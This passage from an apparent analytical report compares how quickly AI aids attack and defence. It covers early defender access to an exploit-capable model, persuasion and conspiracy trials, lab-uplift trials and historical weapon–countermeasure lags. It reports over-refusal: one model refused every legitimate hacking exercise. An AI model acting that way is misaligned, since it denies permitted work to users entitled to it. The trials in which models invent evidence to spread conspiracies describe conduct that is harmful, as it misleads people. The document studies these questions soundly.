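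Giving defenders access first changes who can use a model first, but it doesn't change the order in which capabilities emerge. If a model can find and exploit flaws but not repair them, defenders who get it early can use it to list flaws but have to write the patches themselves. Their head start has to be long enough for them to write those patches.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the strictest version of defenders-first access into practice on 7 April 2026. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave Mythos Preview to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It had no plans for a general release. It also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

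On 22 May, Anthropic reported in its first *Project Glasswing* (2026) update that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. The internet company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners on 2 June, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse.

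Schneier disputes the programme's premise, arguing that Mythos Preview is no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If so, attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with public models, and restricting access to Mythos Preview gave defenders less extra time than it seemed to. Anthropic itself says that public models can find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. The evidence for Mythos Preview's lead is stronger in exploit writing, where it scored far above every public model on ExploitBench that spring.

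### How long the head start lasted

Rivals began to close the gap within months. GPT-5.5, a public model, exploited about three-quarters as many flaws on ExploitGym as Mythos Preview. Its safeguards were off during the test, so an ordinary customer might not have been able to do the same. In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, about three months after Anthropic had predicted that many rivals would need six to 12 months to catch up.

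Models with downloadable weights matter more, because their developers can't withdraw them or reliably prevent misuse. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government assessment of one such model, Kimi K3, published on 23 July. Kimi K3 didn't gain full control through any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while the best closed models did so through an average of 20. It also completed an attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

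By that test, defenders with Mythos Preview still had an advantage in writing difficult exploits three and a half months after the programme began. Their advantage was smaller in attacks on poorly defended networks, which Kimi K3 could sometimes carry out from start to finish, and its safeguards did not prevent the attempts. Attackers often need no more capability than this, and the PaperCut campaign used a DeepSeek model.

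### The withdrawal of HAWK

HAWK shows how well early access can work. It is a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message and that nobody has changed it, and was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Experts had missed the weakness in two years of review.

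Key strength is usually measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles an attacker's work. Reducing the strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the specialist site PostQuantum.com.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so there were no patches to install or users to warn, and the designers could remove the danger by abandoning the scheme. The defence therefore came before deployment, but the case isn't evidence that AI could have repaired HAWK as easily as it attacked it.

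Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. The flaw could let an attacker create a convincing fake of a bank's website. The developers have patched the library, but the makers and owners of those devices still have to install the new version. Replacing HAWK would have been a similar task if it had become a standard before anyone found its weakness.

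### Who can use the head start

For most software, finding a flaw early is only useful to people who can fix it. Several open-source maintainers told Anthropic that they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. By contrast, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a tool for doing so. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to these companies fixing their own code. Control over the code may therefore matter more to defenders than access to the best model.

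Installing a fix can take longer than the head start defenders get. Potter and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. Even a 12-month lead over attackers would end more than three months before the average hospital had finished.

Lohn notes that small organisations also can't afford large security teams or the most talented specialists. Anthropic says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the most advanced tools. Project Glasswing had about 200 partners after its June expansion, which is at most about one in a thousand of that number.

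The programme reached further than this comparison suggests, because a small firm benefits when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs software the firm uses. But those repairs don't fix the firm's own code or its badly configured servers. One respondent to Potter and colleagues' survey was more hopeful, arguing that AI could give everyone basic precautions such as filtering fraudulent messages and correcting bad settings. Those tasks may not require a restricted model.

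Early access can also end suddenly. In June 2026 the US government required licences before Anthropic could provide its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost a defensive tool without warning. That month, The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries* reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was apparently still negotiating its terms of access to Mythos Preview.

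### When safeguards block defenders

Developers who release a capable model to the public usually train it to refuse dangerous requests or add filters that block them. Defenders often make the same requests as attackers, for example when they test their own networks by trying to break into them. Tests by Kassianik and colleagues show how often this can happen. Each model attempted every hacking challenge and every question about past intrusions three times.

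| Model | Attack runs refused, out of 117 | Defence runs with a refusal, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, before account verification | 106 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, before account verification | 39 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 0 |

Fable 5 refused every attack run before using any tools. The challenges were legal exercises on isolated machines, so every one of these refusals blocked a legitimate user. Refusals were much rarer on defensive work. They also did less damage there, because a run counted as having a refusal even if the model later answered correctly, and Fable 5 still earned most of the defensive points. An analyst investigating an intrusion would have lost little, but a specialist hired to test a company's defences could not have used the model.

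DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, refused nothing and solved most of the attack challenges. Strict safeguards on the best closed models may therefore push some defenders towards the open models that attackers already use.

Developers can reduce this drawback by checking who their users are. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Terra's attack score rose from 65.8% to 85.5%, and Sol's rose even more. But GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6%, so something other than verification may also have changed between the two runs.

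On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded its verification programme to three levels of access. Security professionals who qualify have fewer requests blocked. Project Glasswing's members moved into one of those levels. A security company can easily show that it does security work, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used library may find that harder.

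## Trials with people in persuasion and biology

What an AI model can achieve in persuasion or biology depends partly on whether a listener changes their mind or a beginner can put its advice into practice in a laboratory. Benchmarks test the model alone. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without help from AI, then compare the two groups' results. The groups should be alike in other ways, such as education and motivation, so a difference too large to be luck is probably an effect of the AI.

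A model's test score can be a poor guide to its effect on what people can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of specialists on troubleshooting questions in their own field of biology. That summer, beginners who could use o3 and similar models were no more likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks than beginners who had only the internet.

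### How AI changes political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) studied 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with one of 19 AI models, and then rated the statement again. The researchers had told each model which position to argue for. The conversations took nine minutes on average, and participants' opinions moved about 9.4 points further than those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

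The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that appealed to the listener's moral values did worse than those given only the basic instruction. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

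The changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate too. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimate that a model with every persuasive feature they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

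However, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that more inaccurate claims made a conversation more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims. They also told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, the results suggest that models make more mistakes when they pack more claims into a conversation, and that being truthful doesn't make a persuader much less effective.

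A small model can be persuasive. The researchers trained a separate model to predict which of 12 possible replies would change a listener's opinion most. With its help, the small, downloadable Llama 3.1 8B shifted opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, at least as much as a much larger version of GPT-4o did. The predictor was an imperfect verifier, and it narrowed the generation-verification gap for persuasion. Someone who wanted to correct false beliefs could use the same method.

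Human experts now struggle to match AI at persuasion in written conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, 4.6 points less than AI did. Debaters were still 4.1 points behind after coaching in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said in their place.

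The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, with about 51 words per reply instead of 294. This suggests its advantage comes from how much information it can supply in a short time. A fact-checker who answers false claims by hand would face the same disadvantage against an AI that spreads them. Defenders will probably also need AI to keep up in written exchanges.

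### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) drew wide interest in AI as a defence against false beliefs. In this kind of trial, a participant describes a conspiracy theory and an AI model tries to talk them out of it. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several explanations for why this works. Of the changes made to the AI's instructions, only forbidding evidence and reasoned counterargument clearly weakened the effect. Halving the conversations' length made no detectable difference.

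That last result seems to conflict with the debaters' experiment, in which shorter replies eliminated the AI's lead, perhaps because that experiment cut replies much more, to about a sixth of their usual word count. The shorter conversations about conspiracy theories still contained about 18 factual claims each, compared with 26 in the full-length ones.

If evidence is what persuades people, invented evidence might work just as well. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. The same models argued both sides, so the comparison is close to a matched pair. In most of the experiments, the AI was allowed to invent evidence. A fact-checking model rated 91% of the theories false.

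The table shows how far each model moved belief in the intended direction, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Told to promote the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

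When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, it was about as good at spreading a false belief as at reducing one, and the differences were not statistically significant. Of the newer models, Claude was better at promoting the theories and Gemini at arguing against them. The three models shifted belief by an average of about 20 points in each direction.

Both abilities therefore seem to have grown together between GPT-4o and the models of early 2026. The newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation, which may explain some of the growth in both. The security experts surveyed by Potter and colleagues expected AI to be able to deceive people before it could protect them. These trials show no such order, though the experts were asked about fraud rather than conspiracy theories.

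OpenAI's GPT-5.2, by contrast, usually argued against a conspiracy theory when the researchers told it to promote one, and belief fell by 14 points. This shows that a developer can offer a model that is useful for correcting false beliefs and nearly useless for spreading them, although people who want to spread them can choose another model. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was unable to promote conspiracy theories, since it rarely tried.

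The instruction to use only accurate claims had a similar but weaker effect on GPT-4o. It cut the model's success at promoting theories by about two-thirds but hardly affected its success at arguing against them. The model could still mislead people by choosing facts that suggested a false conclusion or by leaving out context.

Defence had some advantages that the averages don't show. With the first version of GPT-4o, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In the last experiment, participants also wrote imaginary social media posts. After the AI had argued against a theory, the proportion who said they would share a post supporting it fell by about 24 percentage points. After Claude or Grok had argued for one, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant.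 People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, although nobody in the trial posted anything.

The choice of participants may favour attack or defence in ways that don't match real life. The participants all started out undecided, with beliefs between 25 and 75 on the scale. Someone who spreads a conspiracy theory can look for undecided people, but a defender often has to persuade committed believers, who may be harder to move and may not want to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with them. Participants in all these trials were also paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would have long, fact-filled political arguments with an AI in their own time.

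### How long the effects last

Much of the effect of a single conversation fades. In the 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after their conversations with GPT-4o and found that between 36% and 42% of the original change remained. In the contests with debaters and other human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after a median of ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4.

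Nobody knows how long a conspiracy belief planted by AI would last without a correction. For ethical reasons, Costello and colleagues debriefed every participant the AI had misled, then had a second AI rebut the false claims. This correction left participants who had talked to the version of GPT-4o without safeguards 5.8 points less convinced of the theory than when they started.

Corrections would probably work less well in real life. The second AI had a full record of the first conversation, so it could rebut the first AI's specific claims, and it spoke to people minutes after they heard them. These people also already knew that the first AI had probably misled them. A health agency or newspaper usually doesn't know what a chatbot has told someone in private, and may never reach that person.

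The 2024 trial reported that AI arguments against conspiracy theories had lasting effects, but it had no group in which AI promoted the theories. Comparing it with the political experiments can't show whether true beliefs last longer than false ones, because the topics and participants differed. An ethical trial could make a fairer comparison by using harmless claims, half of them true and half invented, and correcting the false ones a few weeks later.

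It matters less that a persuasive effect fades if someone can repeat the message. Both a person spreading falsehoods through automated accounts and a public health service with a popular chatbot can contact the same people every week at little cost. An attacker who wants to influence a vote may not need the effect to last beyond voting day.

### Detection as a separate defence

A defender can try to recognise AI-made text, images or voices before they persuade anyone, instead of correcting false beliefs afterwards. Detection differs from fact-checking because knowing whether AI wrote a statement doesn't establish whether it is true. Detection is most useful when the sender's identity matters, such as when a caller imitates a relative's voice and asks for money.

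Knowing that a message comes from AI offers little protection against its arguments. The participants whom AI convinced to believe conspiracy theories knew they were talking to an AI. In *Just the Facts*, the researchers warned some people that the AI would try to persuade them, and the warning did not detectably weaken the effect. The AI in that study was arguing against conspiracy theories, so a warning might work better when the arguments are false.

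Software that checks the claims themselves can be fairly accurate. In the political experiments, an AI model with web search rated the accuracy of claims, and its ratings correlated closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). But checking each claim separately can miss a misleading argument. Costello and colleagues found that even in the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a theory, belief rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second. Software that only counted false statements would have rated those conversations as relatively harmless.

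People who rely on AI to spot falsehoods may get worse at spotting them without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged whether items were true or false, first alone, then with AI, and then alone again. Over that time, their accuracy on the new items they judged alone after using AI fell, and it fell more steeply than their baseline accuracy.

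Another weakness of software for detecting AI-made material is that it usually learns from examples. A detector might learn that certain models often use particular phrases or produce images with certain irregularities. A new model may not produce these patterns, even if nobody designed it to avoid detection. The made-up severity score similarly helped Google identify an AI-written exploit, but a later model might not make that mistake.

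A detector's overall score can hide poor performance on text from the newest AI model. Suppose 95% of the AI-written samples in a detector's test come from older models and 5% come from the newest one. If the detector catches 98% of the older samples and 40% of the new ones, its overall score is about 95%. Once everyone switches to the newest model, it misses 60% of AI-written text.

A detector's warnings also become less trustworthy as its detection rate falls. On a website with 9,500 posts by people and 500 by AI, a detector that catches 95% of the AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones would flag 475 AI posts and 95 human posts. If it caught only 40% of the AI posts, it would flag 200 of them and the same 95 human posts, so the share of flagged posts written by people would rise from about a sixth to about a third. A useful test would report results separately for each AI generator,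 including some that the detector's makers had never seen.

Detectors that learn from examples also tend to lag behind new generators, because their makers need samples from a generator before they can train. That gives attackers a head start with each new generator, even if its output is easy to detect. Developers could avoid the delay by releasing models that add a hidden mark to their output, but they can't stop people from modifying open models to remove it.

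### Beginners in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could help beginners do laboratory work that has both peaceful and harmful uses. In the summer of 2025 they gave 153 people, most of them undergraduates with little experience in biology, access to a laboratory for eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

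Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was not a significant difference. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

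Partial results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. On one of the core tasks, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The researchers also combined all the tasks in an analysis they planned only after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range for that figure, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect.

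Beginners gained much more from AI when they worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Laboratory work also requires practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Beginners may not notice when an AI gives bad advice. The models in the laboratory trial often got technical details wrong, and people who used them more did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this.

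These results come from mid-2025 models, which are now well over a year old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, and specialised biology tools already made fewer in some analyses when the paper came out. People are also getting better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the participants who had AI never showed it a picture of their work, which might have helped it spot problems. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that leading models could do.

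Repeating the trial for every new model would be difficult. According to METR, it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The post, by one of the trial's researchers, suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks still give a reasonable picture. It also says that studies of experts, who might make better use of AI's advice, would be much harder to design.

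The trial can't show whether harmful or protective uses of AI in biology come first, because it had no protective task. Some of the skills it tested are also useful in medical research, so a large benefit from AI would not have been evidence of help with attacks alone. No published trial appears to have measured how much AI helps the same people with comparable defensive work, such as recognising an outbreak early or developing a treatment. Such a trial could use much the same design, with some participants working on a protective task and access to AI randomly assigned within each group.

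### The years it takes to test a drug

Even if AI is good at designing treatments, patients have to wait for clinical trials. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Its developer, the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine (2026), used AI to choose the protein it targets and to design the drug. In an earlier trial, the lung capacity of patients at one dose level rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks.

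Insilico identified the protein at the end of 2019. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company's fastest projects have gone from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months. "But after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic," he told reporters (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

In the final stage of testing, 320 patients will take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose. The table shows the rest of the company's timetable.

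| Step | Planned date | Months after the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First patient joins | September 2026 | – |
| Last patient joins | November 2028 | 26 |
| First results | December 2029 | 13 |
| Application for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
| Approval | September 2030 | 6 |

If everything goes to plan, patients will be able to get the drug almost 11 years after Insilico identified the protein. Without the 18 months of design work, it would still take more than nine years. AI might shorten the 26 months of recruitment by finding suitable patients sooner, but it can't speed up a year of treatment. Insilico therefore already has some of the capability that a defender would need, and the delay is in deployment.

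Rentosertib's trial is only a rough guide to how quickly medicine could respond to a biological attack. The drug treats a disease that progresses slowly, so the trial has to be long, while a treatment for a fast-moving infection might show results within weeks. Regulators can also speed up their decisions in an emergency. Even so, developers have to show that a treatment is safe before giving it to millions of people, an obligation attackers don't have.

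Attackers also face slow physical work, as the beginners in the laboratory found. Defenders have some protections that don't depend on a new drug, such as masks and better ventilation. AI could help plan their use during an outbreak without a clinical trial, if someone had already bought the masks and installed the ventilation.

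## Historical cases of weapons and countermeasures

New weapons have often worked before people had good protection against them. Past cases show how long defenders took to catch up and why, though they can't show which tasks an AI model will learn first. The useful facts about each case are when the attack first worked, when a countermeasure first worked on a large scale, what caused the delay, and whether the attacker's advantage lasted.

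### Poison gas and masks

The first gas attacks of the First World War failed. 1914-1918-Online's *Gas Warfare* describes French tear gas grenades, used from August 1914, as extremely ineffective. *Understanding chemical warfare in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) reports that when Germany fired an irritant at British-Indian troops that October, the troops didn't notice it. The first effective gas attack came on 22 April 1915, when German troops released 150 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. Most of the unprotected French and North African soldiers fled, and the Germans advanced two and a half miles by nightfall.

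Within weeks of the first successful gas attack, the Allies issued cotton masks, hand-sewn by civilian volunteers and soaked in a neutralising solution. These gave the lungs only limited protection (Canadian War Museum, 2014), but British soldiers with simple mouth pads held off nine more chlorine attacks in the same month-long battle. German deserters had shown the French their own rudimentary masks before the first successful attack, but the Allies took little notice because gas had achieved so little up to then.

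A mask that worked against many gases took longer. Jones's *Edward Harrison, who gave his life developing protection against poison gas* describes a small British team that began work in July 1915. The list of gases to guard against exceeded 70 at one point, and the team had a successful design by the end of the year. The army had issued 200,000 of these masks to gunners by June 1916 and had given a smaller version to everyone at the front by early 1917. Design therefore took about six months, and production and distribution took about another year.

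In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which injures the skin as well as the lungs, so a mask was no longer enough. About 14,000 British soldiers needed treatment for it in the first three weeks. British scientists identified the substance within three days, but the army seldom had protective clothing where soldiers needed it.

Gas injured soldiers until the end of the war but did not decide its outcome. Jones puts the number of gas deaths at about 18,000, less than 0.2% of battlefield deaths. Other estimates, which include heavy Russian losses, reach about 90,000, or around 1%.

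### Submarines and convoys

In February 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. With 30 operational submarines, or U-boats, it sank about two ships a day (Abbatiello, 2016, *Atlantic U-boat Campaign*). Protests from neutral countries, above all the United States, twice made Germany hold back. It began its final campaign in February 1917 with 105 U-boats, expecting that sinking 600,000 tons of British shipping a month would force Britain to surrender. In April, U-boats sank about 860,000 tons of Allied and neutral shipping.

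Britain began grouping inbound merchant ships into escorted convoys at the end of that month. By October, 99 convoys had brought in 1,501 ships and lost only ten, according to *Submarines in World War I*. Escorts explain part of this success, but convoys also made ships harder to find. Suppose U-boats find one in ten targets, whether a target is a single ship or a convoy. If 1,500 ships sail alone, the U-boats find 150 and can sink them all. If the ships sail in 100 convoys, the U-boats find ten convoys, and if they sink two ships from each before the escorts drive them off, they sink only 20.

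Navies had used convoys for centuries, but the Royal Navy had twice rejected them for merchant shipping because it had too few escorts and because convoys would slow trade. Breemer (2010), in *Defeating the U-boat*, blames a professional culture that refused to consider the idea seriously, but officers at the time blamed the shortage of ships. Jellicoe wrote to Rear Admiral Sir Dudley De Chair in April 1917 that convoys would first require many more destroyers. Sims wrote to US Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels that the necessary vessels were not available.

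Historians still argue over the delay. The United States entered the war in April 1917 and supplied some of the missing escorts, which supports the officers' account. But evidence from the first months of the Second World War supports Breemer, because ships in convoy were relatively safe then even with weak escorts. The comparison is inexact because those escorts had an early form of sonar.

Britain started convoys within days after war broke out in 1939, but this time the U-boats adapted by attacking on the surface at night, and then by gathering in packs of up to 40 to overwhelm the escorts. *Summary of Antisubmarine Warfare World War II*, an American official analysis, also describes a second delay in using convoys. The United States joined the war in December 1941 but did not introduce them along its east coast until May 1942. Losses then fell there but rose sharply in the Gulf of Mexico.

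The defenders won the decisive battle in May 1943, after long-range aircraft and a small aircraft carrier began to cover the middle of the Atlantic. The defenders sank 37 U-boats in the Atlantic that month. The share of aircraft attacks that sank a U-boat rose from about 1% in the first months of the war to 25% between July 1943 and May 1944. The U-boats never recovered, although Germany was building a much faster type when the war ended.

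According to the American analysis, the U-boat war was still profitable for the attackers. U-boats sank about three merchant ships for each submarine the Allies destroyed, and the Allies also had to pay for a huge fleet of escorts and aircraft. The defence eventually succeeded, but measured by cost, the balance may have favoured attack throughout.

### Bombers and radar

On 13 June 1917, German aeroplanes bombed London in daylight, killing 162 people, and all returned safely. Britain responded with more guns, fighters and observers, and by the autumn the Germans had switched to night raids. They stopped sending aeroplanes to bomb London in May 1918, after heavy losses.

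By the 1930s, faster bombers had again outpaced air defences, because defenders who relied on watching and listening had too little time to get fighters into position. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In February 1935, British scientists first showed that radio waves could detect an aircraft, and by the outbreak of war in 1939 Britain had a chain of radar stations along its coast.

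Radar was useful only as part of a larger organisation. Station crews telephoned their reports to a central room, where staff compared them and removed duplicates. Other staff then directed fighters by radio. In the summer of 1940 this system let Britain meet German raids with a limited number of fighters, without keeping patrols in the air all day, and Germany failed to win control of the sky. Britain had therefore spent most of the five years after the radar test building stations, producing fighters and training people to use the information.

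Britain's air defences gave only partial protection. Germany turned to night bombing in autumn 1940, and British fighters could rarely find bombers in the dark until the following spring. More than 40,000 civilians died in the raids of 1940 and 1941. Richard Titmuss's official history *Problems of Social Policy* (1950) records a pre-war expert estimate of 600,000 deaths in 60 days, but bombing killed about 60,000 British civilians in the entire war.

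### Nuclear missiles and interceptors

Nobody has fired a nuclear missile at an enemy, so these weapons have been shown to work only in tests. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile over its full range in August 1957. Less than four years later, it shot down a ballistic missile in a test, so intercepting a single missile was possible quite early.

Intercepting hundreds of nuclear warheads is much harder than intercepting one. If each interceptor has an independent 90% chance of stopping a warhead, defenders need three for each of 1,000 warheads to reduce the average number that get through to one, which could still destroy a city. They would need 3,000 interceptors, plus more to replace any wasted on decoys. The American Safeguard system had about 100 when it became fully operational in 1975, and Congress voted to close it almost immediately.

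Politics also contributed to the delay. A 1972 treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences because each side feared that interceptors would encourage the other to strike first or build more missiles. Defences have since stopped many conventional missiles, but a country can survive a few of those getting through. The attacker has kept the advantage in a large nuclear attack for nearly 70 years. Nuclear powers have instead relied on the threat of retaliation, which discourages an attack but cannot block one.

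### Computer worms and automatic updates

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The first to cause widespread disruption on the internet appeared on 2 November 1988. By a common but rough estimate, it infected 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those then connected. Within about a day, programmers at several universities had worked out how to stop it.

Getting a fix onto every machine proved much harder than writing one. In July 2001 the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 computers in 14 hours, a month after Microsoft issued the patch. David Moore and colleagues found that in January 2003 the Slammer worm reached 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. The patch for it had been available for six months. No administrator could respond in ten minutes, so only machines that were already protected were safe.

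In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that switched on a firewall by default and urged users to turn on automatic updates. This was probably the first countermeasure to reach ordinary users on a scale that matched the worms. It reduced the attackers' advantage but did not end it. The WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, two months after Microsoft issued a patch, and attackers in 2026 were still exploiting flaws that already had patches.

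### Public-key encryption

Encryption shows that protection can also gain the lasting advantage. Before the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, often by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for strangers to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap. Researchers at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, had already found similar methods but kept them secret.

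RSA, a public-key system from 1977, relies on the difficulty of finding the prime factors of a very large number. Doubling the key length from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the user's slowest calculation take up to about eight times as long. An attacker using the number field sieve, for decades the fastest known way to factor such numbers, needs roughly a billion times as long. Users could therefore stay ahead of faster computers by choosing longer keys. Volunteers broke a 129-digit RSA challenge in 1994, but this did little to threaten users with much longer keys.

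The advantage that encryption gives defenders has limits. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so a single discovery could end the advantage, much as one attack ended HAWK. An attacker can also steal a key or read a message before the sender encrypts it. Encryption also spread slowly, even though it takes little computing. Encrypted pages did not reach half of all pages loaded in Firefox until about 2017, some 40 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper, partly because websites had to buy and manage certificates proving their identity.

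### What caused the delays

The table compares the cases in which an attack came first.

| Threat | Attack first worked | Protection worked at scale | Delay | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas that harms the lungs | April 1915 | Early 1917 | Under 2 years | Design, then production |
| U-boats, First World War | February 1915 | October 1917 | 2 years 8 months | Decision to use convoys, lack of escorts |
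| U-boats, Second World War | September 1939 | May 1943 | 3 years 8 months | Lack of escorts and long-range aircraft |
| Daylight bombers | June 1917 | Summer 1940 | 23 years | Invention of radar, then building a network |
| Intercontinental nuclear missiles | August 1957, in a test | Not yet | Over 69 years | Cost, technical difficulty, politics |
| Computer worms | November 1988 | August 2004 | Nearly 16 years | Installing patches |

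These delays depend heavily on which dates are used. The convoy delay shrinks to eight months if it is measured from the campaign of February 1917. The bomber delay falls to about three years if it is measured from the bombing of Guernica in 1937, and almost disappears if the improved defences of late 1917 count as a success.

The need to invent a countermeasure explains only some of the delay between a weapon and protection against it. Radar required a discovery, and interceptors able to stop a large nuclear attack may require several more. But navies already knew about convoys, and programmers understood the first worm within a day, so faster invention would have saved little time in either case. The long delays in these two cases are evidence about the order of deployment, but almost no evidence about whether protection is harder to devise than attack.

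Poison gas is an intermediate case. The simplest mask existed before the first successful attack. A better one took six months to design, and factories and armies then needed another year to get it to everyone. If AI had designed the better mask in a day, most soldiers would still have waited about a year for it.

### Whether technologies are offensive or defensive

Scholars disagree about whether technologies in general can be labelled offensive or defensive, though the labels seem natural for gas and gas masks. Robert Jervis began much of the modern debate with *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He asked whether it is easier to take territory than to hold it, and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fixed fortress is fairly clearly defensive, but a tank can be used either to invade or to stop an invasion. The situation is most dangerous when attack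 is easier and the weapons look the same, because a state that arms itself for protection then frightens its neighbours.

Keir Lieber's *War and the Engineers* (2005) challenges the common rule that greater mobility helps attackers and greater firepower helps defenders. Lieber tested the rule on railways, modern guns, tanks and nuclear weapons, and concluded that the conventional weapons did not shift the balance the way the rule predicts. Railways, for instance, could carry an invading army to the border, but beyond it the defender controlled the tracks.

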